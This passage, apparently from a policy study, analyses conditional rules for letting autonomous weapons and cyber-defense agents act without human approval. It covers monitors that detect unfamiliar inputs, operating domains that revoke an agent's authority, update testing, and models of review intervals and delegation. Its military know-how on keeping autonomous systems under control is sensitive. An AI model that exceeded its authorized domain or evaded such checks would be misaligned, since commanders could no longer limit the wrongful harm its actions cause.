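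The second and fourth rows show why. The detector measures whether an image is unfamiliar, not whether the network will misclassify it. Images without the added noise were unfamiliar but easy. At 30 degrees, the detector flagged 96% of the images for a network that was right 81% of the time, and 88% for a network that was right 26% of the time. That test used just 114 images of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for a recognizer's performance.

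It could still work as a monitor of conditions if it judged batches of images instead of single ones. Suppose a program raises an alarm when it flags at least 6 of the last 100 images. Familiar images, flagged at a rate of 1.5%, would set off the alarm in about one batch in 200. The real images in the third row would set it off almost every time. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but images from a drone circling one farm would be far from independent. An alarm would also show only that something had changed, and the drone might have fired several times before the hundredth image.

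### Three kinds of condition

These results suggest sorting conditions by who or what can observe them.

| Kind of condition | Examples | Observer | Use in an authorization rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer can read it off | Area, season, look-down angle, software version | A person, or the weapon's own instruments | Grounds for giving permission |
| Only a program can estimate it | Distance from the training data | Software such as the nearest-neighbor detector | Grounds for taking permission away |
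| Nobody can see it in time | A new decoy, a repainted vehicle | Analysts, after the event | None directly, but the rule can limit the harm |

An authorization rule naturally lists conditions that an officer can observe. The weapon can check some of them itself, much as Aegis checks a track's speed against a doctrine statement. These conditions can still be poor proxies for what affects the recognizer. *YOLOatr* (2025) notes that infrared images of targets vary with the weather, the time of day, the viewpoint and the sensor's calibration. An officer can check the time and the weather, but how warm a truck looks also depends on how long its engine has been running, which no report from headquarters will include.

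A program's estimate is better suited to withdrawing permission than to granting it. In the test on real images from similar angles, the least accurate network was right 69% of the time overall and 76% of the time on images that the detector did not flag. A commander who considered 69% too low for automatic fire should hardly accept 76% just because the detector raised no flag. A burst of flags, however, is decent evidence that conditions have changed, and it can reach the crew faster than a message from an analyst. How many unnecessary stops to accept in exchange for this warning depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

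An operating condition can't usefully require that the enemy have no new decoys that fool the recognizer, because nobody could tell when that stopped being true. The danger also depends on the sensor. Paint is more likely to fool a camera than a radar, while a metal frame on a truck might fool a radar more easily. The enemy has every reason to look for such changes and may test several cheap ones until one works.

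A commander can partly solve this problem by replacing the invisible condition with a visible one. For example, the commander could permit automatic mode only if an analyst has compared images of enemy vehicles from the past seven days with the recognizer's library. Anyone can check the date of that comparison. The comparison would miss a decoy that appeared this morning, but it would limit how long an older one went unnoticed. The commander could also cap the number of automatic engagements before someone inspects the results, or permit automatic mode only where a mistaken shot is unlikely to hit civilians or friendly troops. These limits would reduce the damage from the recognizer's mistakes, though they wouldn't make it more accurate.

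### An authorized domain for cyber defense

In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) combine several of these ideas. They propose an authorized operating domain for software agents that defend computer networks, for example by disconnecting an infected machine. The domain has four dimensions: the systems the agent may touch, the times it may act, the sensitivity of the data and the responses it may use. An organization authorizes particular combinations of the four. It could let an agent isolate an office laptop on a normal working day but not a customer database during maintenance.

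The agent is always in one of four states: only advising, taking actions that people can quickly reverse, taking high-impact actions that someone has authorized in advance, or halted. In the example domain, automatic containment falls back to advice when information about planned network changes is missing or out of date.

Under the conditional rule for weapons, drones may keep firing in automatic mode after a condition fails. Kang and colleagues' approach addresses this weakness because it in effect treats an unknown condition as a failed one. A drone built this way would return to semiautomatic mode if it lost its position fix, without waiting for proof that it had left the approved area. The drawback is that an enemy who can jam the position signal can also switch off automatic fire.

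One of their scenarios shows how such a domain can fail. An agent detects a server renaming huge numbers of files, which is typical of ransomware, and isolates it, cutting off a service that customers use. The staff are actually carrying out a planned file move, which the organization had never entered into the agent's domain. Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before isolation, and would suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical system. They would also suspend it if a rehearsal of undoing its actions failed, until the system passed a new test.

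Kang and colleagues illustrated their design with worked scenarios but did not measure it in a real security center. The design also has advantages that a weapon lacks, because staff can reconnect a server but can't undo a missile strike, and an organization can keep a calendar of its own planned changes, while an enemy's plans are secret. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the design is more a source of ideas than a precedent.

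### What a software update does to a permission

Weyns and Andersson describe how changing a system can add areas to its operating domain and remove others. An updated recognizer might perform better in the desert but worse in snow, and a single average score could hide the loss. An update need not cause such a loss. When Eker and colleagues added images from new places, their detector's score on the original collections stayed within half a point of its previous value.

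Retraining is risky even if the data stay the same. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks the same way, each from different random starting values. On held-out simulated images with the familiar noise, the networks' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 97%. On the real images from about 30 degrees, it ranged from 11% to 96%. Two networks with similar accuracy inside the envelope can therefore perform very differently outside it. If a unit had learned from experience that its recognizer worked well at 30 degrees, a routine retraining could invalidate that knowledge without lowering the official test score.

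Pentagon testing policy already addresses part of this problem. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing systems that use AI, warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. It requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after the weapon enters service. Testers must keep an independent set of test data, including unfamiliar examples, and not share it with the developers. They must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a different computer. These duties fall on testers, but a company commander with a standing permission also needs to know whether it still applies after an update.

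A fourth condition for the brigade's drones, C4, would be that permission lapses when the software version changes. It is the easiest of the four to check, since the weapon can report its own version. A recognizer that kept learning in the field would be a new version every day, so C4 works only if the unit freezes the software between approved updates.

Canceling permission would be excessive for an update that only changed the colors on a map. Testers could run the old and new software on the same stored images and compare the outputs. If every label and score were identical, the permission could continue. Otherwise, they would repeat the accuracy tests under each permitted condition. Suppose the true error rate is 3% and the commander wants evidence that it is below 5%. By a standard calculation, testers would need about 630 independent images per condition to have an 80% chance of showing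 this. That might take an afternoon with stored images, but much longer if the update was meant to extend the recognizer to a place where nobody had yet collected images.

The drawback is that units may put off useful updates to keep their permissions. Kang and colleagues' scheme, however, requires organizations to install safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline. The two demands are compatible if the old version keeps its permission while testers examine the new one. But if the update corrects a dangerous fault, such as confusing ambulances with armored vehicles, the old permission should end immediately, and the unit could not use automatic mode until the tests are finished.

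## What a conditional authorization rule gains and costs in numbers

In a simple model with invented inputs, a conditional rule cuts wrongful engagements from about eleven to about three per 10,000 encounters, but about ten more attackers get through. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how many attackers come and how much harm each can do. The model also gives some reason for senior commanders to decide on conditions that change slowly, such as terrain, and to leave fast-changing ones to the crew. Against the shortest-range missiles, a battery's crew may have no time to ask a superior, so only permission given in advance can work.

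### Why the number of attackers matters

Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements in 2003 (18%), but friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the rate was only 4.9 shootdowns per 100,000 sorties. Because there were only two shootdowns, a standard calculation shows that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 18 per 100,000.

Suppose the risk per sortie stays the same in a later campaign with 1,000 sorties and 200 missiles. The expected number of friendly aircraft shot down is then 0.05, and about one engagement in 4,100 is wrongful. The wrongful share falls from 18% to 0.02% only because there are more missiles to shoot at and fewer friendly aircraft to hit by mistake; the crews and software are no better than in 2003.

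The Defense Science Board points to another denominator, the number of chances Patriot had to observe a friendly aircraft, which may have been in the millions with 60 fire units deployed. If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and less than one shootdown per million. Software can therefore be right almost every time and still destroy friendly aircraft, and the risk per sortie probably rises with the number of batteries observing it.

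A commander can turn threat density into a condition for automatic mode. Let $S$ be the number of friendly sorties, $M$ the number of incoming missiles, $r$ the extra friendly shootdowns per sortie that automatic mode causes, and $d$ the extra share of missiles that it stops. If losing an aircraft and letting a missile through are equally bad, automatic mode is worthwhile when $Md > Sr$, or

$$d > \frac{Sr}{M}$$

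Only one of the 2003 shootdowns clearly involved automatic fire, so $r$ was perhaps 1 in 41,000. With nine missiles, automatic mode was justified only if it stopped an extra 11% of them.

For the 2026 war with Iran, the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives more than 10,200 sorties, and Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* reports that defenders intercepted more than 700 ballistic missiles. That is about 15 sorties per missile, compared with about 4,600 in 2003. At the same value of $r$, automatic mode would have to stop only an extra 0.04% of the missiles.

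This comparison is rough because the 2003 error rate may not apply to the systems in use in 2026. The war's best-known friendly-fire case does little to refine it. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the incident to Kuwaiti air defenses, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reporting that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles.

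Density probably matters even more than the formula suggests, because $d$ tends to rise with it as crews become overloaded.

Density can also change within days. Airforce Technology (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates engaged 304 ballistic missiles in the first 17 days of the war, about 18 a day, but intercepted six on the last of those days. A permission based on the average would have been set for three times the actual threat that day.

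### Wrongful engagements with and without the rule

The same kind of arithmetic applies to a learned recognizer. All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Encounters with people or things the weapon must not attack | 10,000 |
| $q$ | Share of encounters outside the validated envelope | 0.1 |
| $e_0$ | Chance of a wrongful engagement per encounter in automatic mode, inside the envelope | 0.0001 |
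| $e_1$ | The same chance outside the envelope | 0.01 |
| $m$ | Chance that the rule fails to withhold automatic mode outside the envelope | 0.2 |
| $T$ | Attackers | 400 |
| $f$ | Chance that the rule withholds automatic mode needlessly inside the envelope | 0.05 |
| $d$ | Extra share of attackers that automatic mode stops | 0.2 |

The expected number of wrongful engagements is

$$W = N\left[(1-q)e_0 + q\,m\,e_1\right]$$

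Without any rule, $m$ is 1 and $W$ is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9. If the rule fails one time in five, $W$ is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. No rule of this kind can remove the 0.9, because those errors happen inside the envelope, where automatic mode is allowed.

The rule's benefit depends on the recognizer being much worse outside the envelope than inside it. In this example, the invented error rate is 100 times higher outside. The radar network described earlier made about 24 times as many errors on new scenes as on familiar ones. With that ratio, the rule cuts wrongful engagements from 3.3 to 1.4. The benefit also shrinks if units seldom leave the envelope. If 1% of encounters fall outside it, the original error rates give 2.0 wrongful engagements without the rule and 1.2 with it.

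Achieving an $m$ of 0.2 is demanding because someone has to state the right conditions, observe that one has failed, judge what follows and act in time. If these four steps succeed independently, each must succeed about 95% of the time for all four to succeed 80% of the time. If each succeeds only 80% of the time, all four succeed 41% of the time and $W$ rises to 6.8.

The formula also assumes that nobody fires wrongfully after the rule withholds automatic mode. If the people who approve each shot err in 0.2% of encounters, they add 1.6 wrongful engagements, for a total of 4.5. The rule would increase wrongful engagements if their error rate exceeded the recognizer's 1%.

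An average does not show whether errors are spread out or clustered. If all the encounters outside the envelope come from one deployment to an untested town, the rule will exclude either all of them or none. There is then an 80% chance of no wrongful engagements in the town and a 20% chance of about ten. The average is still two, but a commander might reasonably give up more to avoid ten in one afternoon than to avoid two in each of five towns.

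### Attackers that get through

Withholding automatic mode also has a cost. If attackers are as likely as other objects to appear outside the envelope, the expected number of extra attackers that get through is

$$L = T\,d\left[q(1-m) + (1-q)f\right]$$

With the invented values, $L$ is 400 × 0.2 × (0.08 + 0.045) = 10, so the rule lets ten attackers through while preventing eight wrongful engagements. It is worthwhile only if a wrongful engagement is at least 1.25 times as bad as a successful attack. With 40 attackers instead of 400, only one gets through, which makes the rule much easier to justify.

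Needless refusals can account for most of this loss, because most attackers arrive inside the envelope. If headquarters withholds automatic mode inside the envelope 20% of the time instead of 5%, the number of attackers that get through rises from 10 to about 21. An approver who refuses whenever in doubt could easily refuse that often.

However, automatic mode may not stop many extra attackers where its recognizer works badly. If $d$ is only 0.05 outside the envelope, the total falls from 10 to about 5. Testers should therefore measure how many real targets a recognizer misses in new conditions, as well as how often it picks the wrong ones.

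The relative harm differs a lot between weapons. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, estimates that failing to launch at a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. The missile estimate is close to a worst case, since many missiles that get through kill nobody. But the rule fails the test with these inputs even if a missile that gets through is only twice as bad as a lost aircraft. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says that drones and missiles that got past the defenses in the 2026 war caused widely reported damage and disruption, although overall interception rates appeared high.

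The rule seems better suited to drones that hunt vehicles than to missile defense. For these drones, an attacker that gets through may be an enemy truck that drives on for another hour, which a commander can often accept. A wrongful engagement, however, might destroy a bus full of civilians.

### Permissions that go stale

A permission goes stale when its conditions have failed but nobody has withdrawn it. Suppose that conditions fail at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that someone reviews them every $R$ hours. Each review renews the permission only if the conditions still hold. The chance that they have failed $t$ hours after a successful review is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. The average of this over the time between reviews gives the share of permitted time that is stale:

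$$s = 1 - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda R}}{\lambda R} \approx \frac{\lambda R}{2}$$

If conditions fail once every 48 hours on average and reviews come every 12 hours, about 11.5% of the permitted time is stale, meaning that conditions have failed since the last review. With reviews every two hours, the share falls to about 2%. For 10,000 encounters spread evenly over the permitted time, the error rates in the table would give 12.4 wrongful engagements with 12-hour reviews and 3.0 with two-hour reviews.

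Delay in withdrawing the permission can cancel much of this improvement. If the order to leave automatic mode takes an hour to reach the unit, the stale share under two-hour reviews doubles to about 4%. Under 12-hour reviews it rises only to about 13%, because most of the delay already comes from waiting for the review. Reviewers can also miss failures, and if they catch 80% of them at each review, the stale share under 12-hour reviews is about 16%.

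More reviews take more of the crew's time. Suppose a review costs as much as $c$ hours of stale permission would. The interval that minimizes the total cost is then roughly

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

For $c = 0.1$ and one failure every 48 hours, the best interval between reviews is about three hours. If conditions fail four times as often, the best interval halves. Fixed reviews at the start of each 12-hour shift would be convenient but too infrequent under these assumptions.

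The weakest assumption is that conditions fail at random. An enemy may time a decoy to appear just after a review, and the weather, traffic and threat may change together when an attack begins. In those cases the calculation is too optimistic, because the permission is most likely to be out of date when the unit is busiest.

### When there is time to ask

Bertuccelli gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein. A Patriot crew and its supporting sensors need about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and send data to the interceptor. These steps take 50 to 100 seconds in total.

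Let $F$ be the missile's flight time, $C$ the time for these steps and $V$ the interceptor's flight time. A request for permission must then fit into $F - C - V$. If the request passes up through $k$ levels, each message takes $x$ seconds and the approver needs $j$ seconds to judge it, asking works only if

$$2kx + j \le F - C - V$$

The table uses an invented value of 30 seconds for both $V$ and $j$. A battery has four levels above it: the battalion, the brigade, the Air Force control center and the area air defense commander.

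| Missile and crew | Time left for asking | Highest level reached with 15-second messages | Highest level reached with 60-second messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Samoud, 3-minute flight, slow crew | 50 seconds | None | None |
| Al Samoud, 4-minute flight, quick crew | 160 seconds | Area commander | Battalion |
| Al Hussein, 6-minute flight, slow crew | 230 seconds | Area commander | Battalion |
| Al Hussein, 7-minute flight, quick crew | 340 seconds | Area commander | Brigade |

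These figures are generous because they assume detection at launch. They also cover only one missile. If several Al Husseins arrive together in the third case and the brigade judges them one after another, it has time to judge only five. Engaging the sixth would require either a decision by the battery or permission given earlier.

Advance permission avoids this limit, but works only if conditions change slowly compared with the time needed to review them. If terrain conditions fail once in 48 hours on average, the chance that they fail during a two-minute exchange with headquarters is less than 0.1%. If fishing boats enter or leave the area every five minutes on average, headquarters' answer will be out of date about a third of the time. Headquarters can therefore decide whether a recognizer suits a region, but it should leave checking for boats to the crew or to an automatic check by the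 weapon.

Sea-based missile defense has the same problem. Williams (2011), in *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*, notes that a ship may have only seconds to engage, so its captain may have to hold engagement authority. Strategic considerations may instead keep that authority at the highest level. When North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles over a weekend in July 2009, the United States had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for its own territory, but no clear policy for tactical missiles aimed elsewhere.

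Williams favors "command by negation," in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. Messages arrive no faster than under a rule of prior approval, but the risk from a late one changes from letting an attacker through to letting a wrongful shot happen.

### Where authority should sit when knowledge is local

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms, where managers have the right to decide but their subordinates know more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows too little will approve whatever a reasonably trustworthy subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority.

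Their model also helps to estimate what formal authority is worth. Let the superior's best choice be worth 1 to the superior. The superior is informed with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. The subordinate's preferred choice is worth $\alpha$ to the superior on average. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the superior's expected payoffs are

$$U_{\text{keep}} = E + (1-E)e\alpha$$

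$$U_{\text{delegate}} = e\alpha + (1-e)E$$

Keeping authority at the brigade rather than giving it to the company is worth $Ee(1-\alpha)$, where $E$ and $e$ are the probabilities that the brigade and the company know the local conditions, and $\alpha$ is the probability that they want the same thing. Authority matters only when both are informed and want different things. If the brigade knows the conditions 20% of the time, the company knows them 70% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.9, keeping authority is worth just 0.014.

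Delegation can have a larger benefit, because subordinates put more effort into learning about a decision that nobody can overrule. In this example, raising the company's share of informed decisions from 70% to just over 72% would be enough to cancel the advantage of keeping authority.

Aghion and Tirole also show that superiors approve more readily when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent. This can help a firm by encouraging subordinates to take the initiative, but in a weapons unit it can remove the only check that the reserved authority was meant to provide. A brigade that handles requests from 20 companies during an attack might approve nearly all of them, which would leave it with only formal control of the mode.

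Their version of "contingent delegation" is close to the rule examined here. A subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior steps in, at some cost, if the result looks bad enough. But while a firm can cancel a project after it starts, a commander who steps in after a missile hits an aircraft can only prevent the next shot.

The model also assumes that people are either perfectly informed or know that they are uninformed, so a superior knows when to defer. But the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were confident and wrong.

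Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route: a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless their aims differ a lot relative to the superior's uncertainty. A simplified example makes the comparison clearer. Suppose the right minimum visibility for automatic mode varies from place to place around an average of 2 kilometers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The company knows the right value but always sets the limit 0.2 kilometers too low, because it wants the mode's protection. If harm grows with the square of the error, delegation costs 0.2² = 0.04, while a fixed limit of 2 kilometers costs 0.5² = 0.25. The brigade should delegate unless the company's bias exceeds half a kilometer. (Reports from the company could improve the brigade's limit, which this example ignores.)

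Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this with a model in which a veto beats delegation if it discourages subordinates from pursuing bad proposals they would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are common enough. A brigade's veto could, for example, discourage a company from asking to use automatic mode in untested places, and would then be useful even if the brigade almost never used it.

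Both sides of that argument assume that the subordinate knows more than the superior, but a company may know less than its brigade about the recognizer's tests. The theory is therefore a weak argument for letting the company make the whole decision, but a fairly strong one against asking a distant officer to approve each use.

### Advance permission for nuclear weapons

Nuclear planners faced the same trade-off between $W$ and $L$ with far more at stake. The political scientist Feaver (2017) calls it the "always/never dilemma": the weapons must always be available when leaders need them, but must never be used by accident or without authority. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, an unusually high degree of civilian control, which can make the other two harder to reconcile.

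The United States first gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons for air defense. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes a 1955 panel under MIT president James Killian that wanted nuclear warheads as the main weapon against Soviet bombers. The panel argued that warning of an attack would leave too little time to get presidential permission. President Eisenhower signed an authorization in April 1956.

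Broader instructions followed in 1959 and 1960. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), they listed specific kinds of major attack, and the authority they gave lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority through "accident or misinformation." A Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) memorandum to the Atlantic commander left the separate air defense authorization unchanged.

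Feaver and Geers argue that this arrangement prevents an enemy from disabling the weapons by cutting communications or killing the president, and lets the president make the permission as narrow as necessary. They say it is also far cheaper than building communications that can survive any attack. They consider the case much stronger for defensive weapons, which have little time to act and may do less harm if used by mistake.

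Their objections apply to learned recognizers too. Leaders find it hard to write conditions for situations they can barely imagine, and hard to take authority back during a fast-moving crisis. Publishing some of the conditions may deter an attack, but it also helps an enemy plan around them. For example, an enemy that learned drones lose automatic mode in fog would have a reason to move in fog.

The nuclear permission took effect when communications failed, so its designers could not rely on a lock that needed a code from higher command. The commander had to hold everything required for a launch. Drone designers, by contrast, can let a company use automatic mode without a radio link and still have the software block it outside areas mapped as tested.

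The precedent is limited in other ways. Up to seven very senior commanders held the nuclear authority, while an army might have hundreds of company commanders with armed drones. A recognizer's conditions describe how well the software works, not an enemy's attack as the nuclear conditions did. Nobody ever used the nuclear authority, so there is no record of how often a commander would have misjudged the conditions.

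The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 tested what happens when leaders withdraw a standing permission. The air defense arrangements had not anticipated bombers from the south, and when that threat appeared, the Joint Chiefs limited units around Florida to conventional warheads unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defense, replied that most sites with Nike-Hercules antiaircraft missiles had no conventional warheads. A later check found two at each of 34 sites. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so it could obey the order and still fight. At most other sites, the same order would have left almost nothing to fire. Before withholding automatic mode, a commander would similarly need to know how well each unit can defend itself without it.
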